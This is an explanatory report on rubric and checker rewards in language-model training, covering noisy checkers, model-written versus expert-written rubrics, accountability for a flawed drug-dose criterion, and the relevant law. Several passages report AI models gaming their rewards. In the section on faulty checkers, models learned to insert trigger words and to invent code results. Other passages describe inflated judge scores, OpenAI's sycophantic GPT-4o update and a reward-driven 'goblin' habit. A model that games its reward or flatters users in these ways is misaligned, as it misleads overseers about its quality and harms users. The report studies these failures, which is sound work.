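A reward can contain a surprising number of random errors before training fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the useful quantity is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of bad answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of good ones that it rejects. *J* is the gap between the average reward for a good answer and for a bad one. If a checker accepts 20% of the bad answers and rejects 10% of the good ones, the averages are 0.2 and 0.9, and *J* is 0.7. In theory, a model with random errors in its reward still learns as long as *J* is above zero, only more slowly.

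One study in the review flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2). A Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, versus 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, so we can't rely on the theory for every model.

Errors that follow a pattern can be far worse than random ones, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model started writing code and making up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, its success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under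 a sound checker. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, because even a rare error can become common once the model is rewarded for triggering it.

The certified mail criterion is easy to satisfy in this way because it takes only one sentence. The harm would probably be closer to the "Certainly" case, since a memo can contain that sentence and still be good otherwise. It would also be smaller, because the sentence earns 5 of 25 points rather than the whole reward. The criterion affects the ranking only if some memos in a batch meet it and others don't. Once every memo includes the claim that certified mail is compulsory, the criterion no longer affects the ranking, but by then the model has learned the mistake.

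The rubric experiments show a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of new medical credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 15% to 21% of the new credits were wrong, with no upward trend.

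Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still left problems. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained under that judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the rubrics, in which about 90% of the weight rewards including something and only about 9% rewards avoiding a fault.

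*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points, which lets a model offset a missed emergency with several pieces of easy advice. Rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the same training criteria, without changing their wording, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up points clearly matters. The experiment doesn't explain the rest, though some of it could have the same cause, because points from different groups were still added together.

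Missing criteria seem to do less harm than reversed ones. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which turning rubrics into their opposites cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered them gradually. The reversal is an extreme case, since few real rubrics are wrong in every line.

### Clearer wording and agreement with people

If judges misread a criterion, an obvious remedy is to rewrite it until they agree on what it means. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) with five judges from three companies. They had the judges grade news summaries, medical answers and chatbot conversations, and found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

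On the news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the control clauses barely raised it, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

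Suppose a lawyer writes the criterion "Explains the deadline clearly", meaning that the memo should show how to count the days. A model asked to remove the ambiguity might change it to "States the deadline in the first paragraph". Every judge can apply the new version consistently, but none of them checks whether the memo shows how to count the days.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because consensus rose on only one dataset and a small change in agreement with people could have gone undetected. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the graded items. Han and Kim still sensibly advise using the judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. For the lease rubric, a developer could also ask the lawyer what an ambiguous clause should mean.

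### Adding criteria during training

Some faults in a rubric appear only after training has begun. For example, models trained on rubrics have learned to praise their own answers, which can persuade a judge that their advice is relevant. Someone writing the rubric before training is unlikely to anticipate this.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the model is still learning. The process starts with a human-written rubric and repeats these steps throughout training:

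1. The model being trained writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. A second model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns those differences into new criteria with weights, and then removes duplicates. About eight usually remain.
4. The judge scores the answers with the old and new criteria together, and training continues from those scores.

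The comparison resembles a preference labeler's work, but it produces a written reason that can apply to other answers. Rezaei and colleagues also had o3-mini look at one answer at a time, which worked less well on most tests.

The table compares a Qwen model before this training, after training on fixed human-written rubrics, and after training with the added criteria. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. The GPQA figures come from separate training runs with expert rubrics.

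| | AlpacaEval, % won | AlpacaEval adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, % won | GPQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Fixed rubrics plus new criteria | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The added criteria helped on every test, but on AlpacaEval they raised the win rate by 8.6 points before the adjustment for length and only 2.4 after it. The fixed rubrics' own gain of 16.4 points disappeared after the same adjustment. Rubrics evidently don't protect a model from the bias toward longer answers that affects preference labels.

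The method also can't repair the certified mail criterion, because it adds criteria and never deletes any. The mathematical argument for it assumes that the true standard consists of the criteria already in the rubric plus some missing ones:

$$\text{true score} = \text{points from written criteria} + \text{points from missing criteria}$$

On that assumption, the possible error in training shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria shrinks. The assumption fails if a written criterion is wrong. Memo B has 19 points and memo A has 16, so A can get back in front only if new criteria happen to give it more than 3 points that B doesn't earn. If both versions of the model always recommend certified mail, comparing their answers won't reveal a difference to write about. And o3-mini can add mistaken criteria of its own, which affect training without a lawyer having read them. (Rubrics written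 entirely by models raise this problem more generally.)

### Finding the mistake and deleting it

The advantage of a wrong criterion is that someone can read it. A property lawyer who sees "valid only if sent by certified mail" can object at once. If the developer has kept the judge's verdicts, they can delete the criterion and restore the scores of 0.80 and 0.70 without any new grading.

Correcting the same mistake in preference labels would be much harder, because labels don't include reasons. The developer would have to suspect that some labelers thought certified mail was required, collect new labels on pairs that isolate this belief, and retrain the reward model.

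Separate verdicts also help to find criteria that the judge applies badly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software that grades each criterion separately, requires an explanation for every verdict and measures agreement on each criterion. In a test on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, a Gemini judge's total scores put the conversations in a similar order to the reference labels, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Yet the judge recognized only 14% of the answers that were too long, a failure that the total scores alone would not have revealed.

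But such statistics can't reveal that the certified mail criterion is wrong. Judges would agree almost perfectly on whether a memo says that certified mail is compulsory, so the criterion would look like one of the most reliable in the rubric. Only a reader who knows what the lease allows could find the mistake. If the developer has already trained a model with the criterion, deleting it corrects only later scores, and the model will keep telling tenants to use certified mail until further training changes that behavior.

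## Can AI models write the criteria instead?

Every new prompt needs its own rubric, and experts charge for each one, so developers have handed part, and sometimes all, of the writing to language models. These arrangements differ mainly in what the expert still does.

In the most traditional arrangement, experts write every criterion and a model at most checks them. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flagged criteria that seemed compound or ambiguous, but the flags only set the order of review. An expert then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each flagged criterion. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds of review.

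A model can also write the rubric from a reference answer. The lawyer writes the lease memo that a client would get, and the model turns it into weighted criteria. The lawyer still supplies the legal knowledge, but the model decides what an answer must contain and how much each point counts.

A model can also infer criteria from experts' reactions. For example, a lawyer might comment in the margins of drafts, or just pick the better of two memos, without writing any criteria.

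Some developers have a model write the criteria without any expert. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to write up to ten yes-or-no criteria. The prompt describes the model as a senior domain expert who knows how practice differs from the textbook, but this description doesn't give the model any practical experience.

### Human and model rubrics on hard pairs

The best evidence against leaving people out comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, choosing pairs likely to mislead a judge. In many, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or more neatly formatted. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two rubrics.

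Human raters and a Gemini model picked the better answer in each of 100 randomly sampled pairs, using either the human rubric or one that Gemini wrote.

| | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini as judge | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human rubric lowered performance by about 30 points, while replacing the human rater lowered it by only 7 to 9. Deciding what to check was evidently the hard part. The sample is so small that each percentage could be off by several points, but the gap between the rubrics is far too large to be due to chance. On the full set, seven judge models did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with their own.

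One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. If the tenant in the lease question hasn't named a state, a model could easily make the same mistake by writing a rubric that rewards any memo that confidently states a deadline.

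Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32.

RubricBench provides only limited evidence about whether models can replace lawyers and physicians. Its nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students with experience evaluating language models, so the benchmark compares models mostly with careful people and only partly with professional experts. The researchers also kept some pairs because judge models had reasoned badly about them, which biases the benchmark against models.

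Models do much better on less selective tests. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write rubrics for nine other sets of answer pairs. The rubrics favored the preferred answer 70.1% of the time, and 77.1% after up to seven rounds of attack and repair. In each round, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and a second model revises the rubric to catch the fault. The study had no human rubrics for these pairs, so it can't show how much of the gap between model and human rubrics remains.

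Old results in this field can mislead. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Flash-Lite's unrefined rubrics scored between 54% and 71% on the four parts of the same benchmark, although with a different judge.

But the gap on RubricBench has not closed. The newest result, from November 2026, is in *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026). Its system looks for requirements that recur in old human rubrics on quite different subjects. For example, if a hotel must cost at most $300 in total, the system can borrow a check for mandatory fees from a restaurant rubric. Using 917 human rubrics, it raised accuracy on 230 unseen pairs from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to human-written rubrics.

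### Starting from a reference answer

Another way to test rubrics is to train a model with them, since even an imperfect rubric can be useful for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts with rubrics from different sources. They then used the physicians' criteria to grade its answers to 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

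| Who wrote the training rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| A model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from, even though the test probably favored the physicians. Their rubrics came from the same project as the criteria used for grading.

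Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but according to Scale AI's summary of their work, either a human expert or a stronger model can write the guiding answer. The experiment therefore shows that a good answer helps, but not whether an expert has to write it. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2% without any reference, close to the physicians' result. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones may need less help.

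A reference answer can also be a poor guide to what its author would require. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric generator built by the data vendor Handshake. While building it, Handshake found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on HealthBench's own human-written criteria. If the lawyer's memo doesn't mention how to deliver the notice, a rubric derived from it probably won't either.

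Penalties are another weak point. Gunjal and colleagues dropped all the model-written penalties from training and got the same score, 37.2%. They suggest that foreseeing a model's typical mistakes may take human experience. Rubricon tries to discover the mistakes instead:

1. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the software picks the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's.
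2. It adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any explicit requirement that the rubric lacks.
3. A model writes deliberately bad answers, and a reviewer model lists their faults. Faults that the rubric missed become new criteria.
4. A model writes an answer that aims to meet every criterion, and the reviewer looks for what is still missing.
5. The software deletes criteria that weak answers meet clearly more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could meet.

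Writing bad answers helped more than any other step. But the finished rubrics' rankings of eight models' answers to each task had an average rank correlation of only 0.428 with the rankings from the experts' rubrics. At that level, the two rubrics put roughly 65% of answer pairs in the same order. The best result, 0.516, was on PRBench, where the generator also had the experts' written reasoning.

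### Learning from choices and comments

Preference labels can also be used to train a model to write rubrics, even though rubrics were supposed to improve on them. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports, with three people judging each of the 5,651 pairs. The researchers then trained a Qwen model to write rubrics, mainly by rewarding it when the preferred report scored higher under its rubric.

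The trained model's rubrics identified the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5's rubrics and 48.8% for one general rubric applied to every question. A report-writing model also scored higher on a research benchmark when trained with the trained model's rubrics (49.3) than with GPT-5's (43.4).

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two of their experts agreed, as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the test labels are majority votes of three. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and on the rest two out of three sided with the majority, so the average expert matched it

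$$0.578 + 0.422 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 86\%$$

of the time. This is somewhat flattering, since each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, but it leaves the rubrics more room to improve than 71.4% would suggest.

This approach still requires human work. Three judgments on each of 5,651 pairs come to about 17,000, and each requires reading two long reports. The approach saves work later, when the model writes rubrics for new questions without more labels.

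Collecting margin comments takes less effort where experts already write them as part of their job. Yoshida and colleagues, who infer rubrics from such comments, also had a model revise the criteria wherever they failed to predict a reviewer's remarks. The predictions averaged 4.93 out of 10 across nine tasks, compared with 2.90 without a rubric. But the gains were small on the two tasks with real comments. On essay reviews, the rubric raised the score from 7.98 to 8.71, while just showing the model three similar past comments raised it to 8.39.

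Expert examples can also correct a model's bias toward its own style. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model-written text scored higher than expert prose on a model's first criteria for scientific writing. After four rounds of revising the criteria against expert examples, the experts' text scored higher.

### Thirty dollars or two cents

The best case for having AI models write the criteria instead of experts is a study of medical notes. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, software that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's chart. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 wrote one.

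A clinician's rubric had to pass a test to be accepted. The clinician chose the best and worst of several notes, and an LLM judge then used the rubric to grade each one three times. The best note's lowest score had to be higher than the worst note's highest. Only about half of the rubrics passed. The clinicians spent 919 hours in all, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which comes to about $29.50 at $100 an hour. O3's rubrics cost about $0.02 each and didn't have to pass the test.

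For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, the researchers ranked ten notes per case by each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If no notes tie, tau has a simple relation to the share of pairs that two rubrics put in the same order:

$$\text{share in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

| | Two clinicians' rubrics (median τ) | A clinician's and o3's (median τ) |
|---|---|---|
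| First four versions | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. However, about two-thirds of this convergence came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Hyperscribe had improved so much that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, which left little to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest partly to better model-written rubrics. But o3 seems to have written each case's rubric only once, in which case only the notes had changed. Clinicians could also start from a pre-filled rubric, which may have made theirs more like o3's.

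### How both sets of results can be true

RubricBench tests whether a rubric can identify the better of two answers when the worse one looks good. The clinical study measures how similarly two rubrics rank ten notes. Clinicians' own rubrics put only about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order (a tau of 0.40), so o3 could match that level of agreement without being right about the difficult cases.

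The models also worked from different material. O3 had a transcript of the visit and the patient's chart, and its criteria only had to check that the note recorded them faithfully. Shah and colleagues deliberately left out the quality of the medical decisions. In RubricBench, a model had only the prompt, which often didn't state the crucial requirement, as with the missing interest rate.

Results also vary between subjects. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a paper on grading short answers, model-written rubrics sometimes replaced human ones without harm and sometimes did worse. The model-written rubrics tended to be more detailed, which could draw attention away from the short distinctions that human graders relied on.

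Comparing whole systems is easier than any of these tests. Suppose a rubric writer's criteria favor the better system's answer in 60% of cases, with independent errors. Over 100 cases, there is about a 97% chance that the criteria will favor the better system more than half the time. As with labelers' votes, this fails if the errors share a bias, such as a preference for one system's style. The study by Shah and colleagues compared notes within each case, so it doesn't directly test comparisons of whole systems.

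A company that wants to know whether a new version of its product beats the old one may therefore do well with cheap rubrics. Training depends on comparing one model's answers to the same prompt, which are often similar. RubricBench's hard pairs seem more relevant to training, although the results of Gunjal and colleagues show that training can succeed with rubrics that would probably misjudge many of those pairs.

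### From author to reviewer

Experts can also correct criteria drafted by a model. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review Rubricon's output. They say this still saves an enormous amount of time, but they give no figure. The advice suits Handshake, which sells experts' work, but a correlation of 0.428 also supports it. The researchers don't say whether Handshake already uses the software on clients' projects. If it does, it may be giving contractors model-written drafts to correct, even though it forbids them to draft with a chatbot themselves.

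Reviewing AI-written criteria can take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues compared the output of several rubric generators with human rubrics, which mostly had four to six criteria. One generator wrote an average of 15.4 criteria, of which 72.6% matched nothing in the human rubric, and it found only 47.5% of the human criteria. To turn such a draft into the human version, a reviewer would have to reject about 11 criteria and think of two or three missing ones. Not all of the 11 would be wrong, since the matching was strict. Missing criteria are harder to catch than bad ones because the reviewer has to notice them without any prompting.

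Expert review can miss problems in rubrics drafted by AI models. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics. Six experts revised them, then exchanged and polished them in a second round. Rubric development took about 150 hours. The team then had people make presentations of varying completeness for 30 of the tasks and checked whether the rubrics scored them as expected. This test revealed more problems that both rounds of review had missed. The team fixed these, but the rubrics for the other tasks may well have similar problems.

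*APTER* (2026) gives reviewers a harder job. Experts who disagree with the judge's score have to work out whether the answer is bad, the judge misread a criterion, the rubric is flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric need changing. Each problem needs a different fix. An excellent lawyer may never have had to tell these problems apart, so this kind of review takes at least as much skill in test design as writing the rubric.

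Reviewers may defer too much to the draft. A lawyer given fifteen plausible criteria for a lease dispute may check whether each is correct without asking what matters in the dispute, as they would have to if they started with a blank page. They are especially likely to leave out tacit knowledge, because nothing in the draft reminds them of it. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured deference. A vendor could measure it by planting errors and omissions in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

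Five minutes of review by a clinician at $100 an hour costs $8.33, more than 400 times as much as o3's draft. The expert's time is still nearly all the cost of a reviewed rubric, so a vendor that wants to save more has to shorten the review.

### What authors stand to lose

If reviewing an AI-drafted rubric takes six minutes and writing one takes eighteen, a vendor needs a third of the hours for the same number of rubrics. Experts would lose two-thirds of this work if orders stayed the same, and orders would have to triple to make up the loss. They might grow that much, because cheaper rubrics would let developers cover more subjects. There seems to be no public data on whether vendors pay experts less for reviewing rubrics than for writing them.

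Experts would probably have less bargaining power as reviewers than as authors, even at the same rate of pay, because if they quit, the vendor would still have a draft rubric that it could sell after a lighter check. A specialist who is hard to replace, such as a lawyer who knows New Hampshire's wiretapping law, would lose the least.

The rubrics experts have already written may weaken their position further. Deng and colleagues' system needs a stock of human rubrics, and Mercor's contractors give up their rights to what they write. Lv and colleagues say they want to turn "a recurring annotation burden into a reusable source of supervision", but annotators earn recurring income from that work.

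Vendors have different interests in automation. Surge AI argues for expert-written rubrics over purely synthetic ones and cites RubricBench in support. It also compares its own training gains with those of a method from Meta, but admits that the comparison is "suggestive rather than controlled". *Complex-IF and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,000 examples with Surge's expert rubrics improved a small model's instruction following by 15.5 points and a large one's by 12.2. Those are large gains from little data, but they don't show that the experts were necessary without a comparison to model-written rubrics for the same prompts.

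How vendors pay reviewers could matter as much as the rate. A reviewer who gets a fixed fee for each approved draft earns the most by approving quickly. A bonus for each important requirement the reviewer finds missing from the draft would reward the part of the job that models do worst.

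## Who answers for a flawed criterion?

In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 milligrams to 5 for standard tablets. Women clear the drug more slowly than men, and some who took 10 milligrams at bedtime still had enough in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

Suppose a physician who learned the old dose of zolpidem writes a training rubric for a question from a woman who can't sleep. From memory, the physician writes a criterion worth 8 points, "Gives a starting dose of 10 mg of zolpidem". A second physician of about the same age approves it, and a developer trains a model with the rubric. Months later the model recommends the old dose to a woman through a health app, and she crashes her car on the way to work.

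### One outdated dose, from author to patient

| Who | Could they have known? | Could they have fixed it? | What binds them? | Could anyone identify them later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Yes, from the drug's current label | Only before submitting it | A contract with the vendor | Yes, from the vendor's account records |
| The reviewer | Yes, in the same way | Only before approving it | A similar contract | Yes, if the vendor logs reviews |
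| The vendor | Yes, if it asked for sources | Before delivery; afterwards it can only warn the developer | A private contract with the developer | Yes, by the developer |
| The developer | Yes, by checking doses against a drug database | Yes, at any time | Product liability and parts of the EU AI Act | Yes |
| The company behind the app | Yes, by testing the model's answers | Only in its own app | The developer's terms and product liability | Yes |

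The LLM judge's training text may well have included the newer dose. But the developer asks it only whether an answer gives 10 mg, so it awards the points to any answer that does. Asking a second model whether each criterion conflicts with the current label would take little effort, though that model could also be out of date.

The author caused the error by not looking up the dose. The reviewer shares the blame, and so does the vendor if it never asked for a source or left no time to find one. Correcting the error is mostly up to the developer, which has the rubric, the training records and the model. An author who notices the error a month later has usually lost access to the rubric and may not know who the client is.

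The injured woman's realistic targets for compensation are the developer and the company behind the app. A malpractice claim against the author would almost certainly fail, because the author never treated her and has no contract with her.

These responsibilities are even more separate if the FDA changes the dose a month after the author writes the criterion. Nobody was careless, but the criterion still needs correcting. By then, the author's project has probably ended, and the vendor has delivered the data. Unless a contract provides for updates, only the developer has a reason to keep checking the drug's label.

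Tracing a bad answer back to a criterion takes some work. Old web pages also give the 10 mg dose, so the model might have made the mistake without the rubric. Suppose the developer has kept copies of the model from before and after rubric training. If a share $p_0$ of the earlier copy's answers give the wrong dose, and a share $p_1$ of the later copy's do, then

$$\text{share of wrong doses due to this stage} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

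With a wrong-dose rate of 20% before this stage and 60% after it, the stage accounts for about two-thirds of the wrong doses. If the developer kept its rubrics, it can then search them for "zolpidem" in seconds. To confirm that the criterion was responsible, the developer would have to train a copy of the model without that criterion.

### Corrections that developers have made in public

No developer seems to have publicly withdrawn an expert-written training rubric because of a factual mistake. Such mistakes may be rare, but hardly anyone outside the companies could find one. The closest documented cases, all from OpenAI, concern software tests and reward signals.

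| Fault | Who found it | How long it lasted | What OpenAI withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tests in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's auditors | About 18 months | Its reporting of scores |
| Bad tests in SWE-Bench Pro | Outside programmers, then OpenAI | 135 days after OpenAI recommended it | Its recommendation |
| A sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Users and staff, after testers had doubts | About three days before the rollback began | The update |
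| A reward that favored goblins | Users and staff | About four months after the first clear sign | A personality setting, the reward and some training data |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI later audited 138 of the problems again, with at least six engineers on each, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the code. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem. A lawyer writing a grading criterion would make much the same mistake by requiring certified mail when a courier would do.

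OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But with 82 faulty problems, at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI had looked into the tests partly because progress had slowed. With the zolpidem criterion, there would be no slowdown to serve as a warning, because the model's training score rises as it learns the wrong dose.

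OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a test set from Scale AI. Within a day, a programmer who had gone through 100 of its tasks publicly warned against it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the advice. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the retraction to July 8.

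By then, the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that this model passed. Some tests were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. Such faults inflate scores, so a developer has less reason to look for them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

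Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automatic tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI now says that decision was wrong and accepts that interpreting user feedback was its responsibility. It also promised to let such concerns block future launches. The testers knew enough to raise a doubt but had no power to act on it. A physician who objects to a rubric after delivering it is in the same position.

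The goblin case is the closest parallel to the outdated dose. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The investigators found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious. A personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

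The investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the versions with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples. In March 2026 the company retired the setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it picked up the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

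OpenAI doesn't say who designed the Nerdy reward or whether it used a rubric. The case shows that a developer can trace an odd behavior to one reward if it has enough records and the behavior involves a word that is easy to search for. Goblins are also easy to notice, whereas a user who reads "10 mg" has no reason to suspect an error and complain.

### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act's documentation rules come fairly close to covering grading criteria, though they don't mention rubrics. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The documentation must describe the training process, where the data came from and what the model is "designed to optimise for". That phrase can fairly be read to cover rubric rewards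 in general terms.

For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe how the developer evaluates them, including "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations". This covers the criteria used in testing, but a developer could probably comply by writing that physicians graded medical answers with weighted rubrics. The Act doesn't explicitly require developers to list individual criteria or give a source or author for each one.

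Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for these models to help show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. The code includes a standard form on which companies describe how they obtained and selected their data, including how people annotated it. It is unclear whether writing a criterion counts as annotation. The Commission's AI Office can request the completed form, but the form isn't public.

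Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, along with possible corrective measures. This could apply to the car crash if the developer learned that its model's advice had led to it. The report would mention the criterion only if the developer's own investigation traced the advice back to it.

A **product liability** claim doesn't require anyone to find the flawed criterion. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. The injured woman would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The developer couldn't use its terms of use to exclude liability. It could also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the software safe,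 which matters if the dose changed after the model's release.

If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The order could cover a training rubric. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

A developer could still raise a difficult argument against her claim, that a wrong dose is only bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. The woman's lawyer would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced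 the dose. Courts haven't settled this.

American courts have drawn a similar line between products and the ideas they express. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. A rubric that rewards a wrong dose is arguably part of a chatbot's design, although the harm comes through the chatbot's words.

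### The outside auditors

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports.

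According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls are for areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for stopping models from hacking other systems. No data vendor signed the accord, and the quoted commitments don't mention grading criteria or training data. An auditor checking whether a company's biosecurity tests work would have good reason to read the rubrics behind them, but a question about insomnia is well outside the listed areas.

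The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

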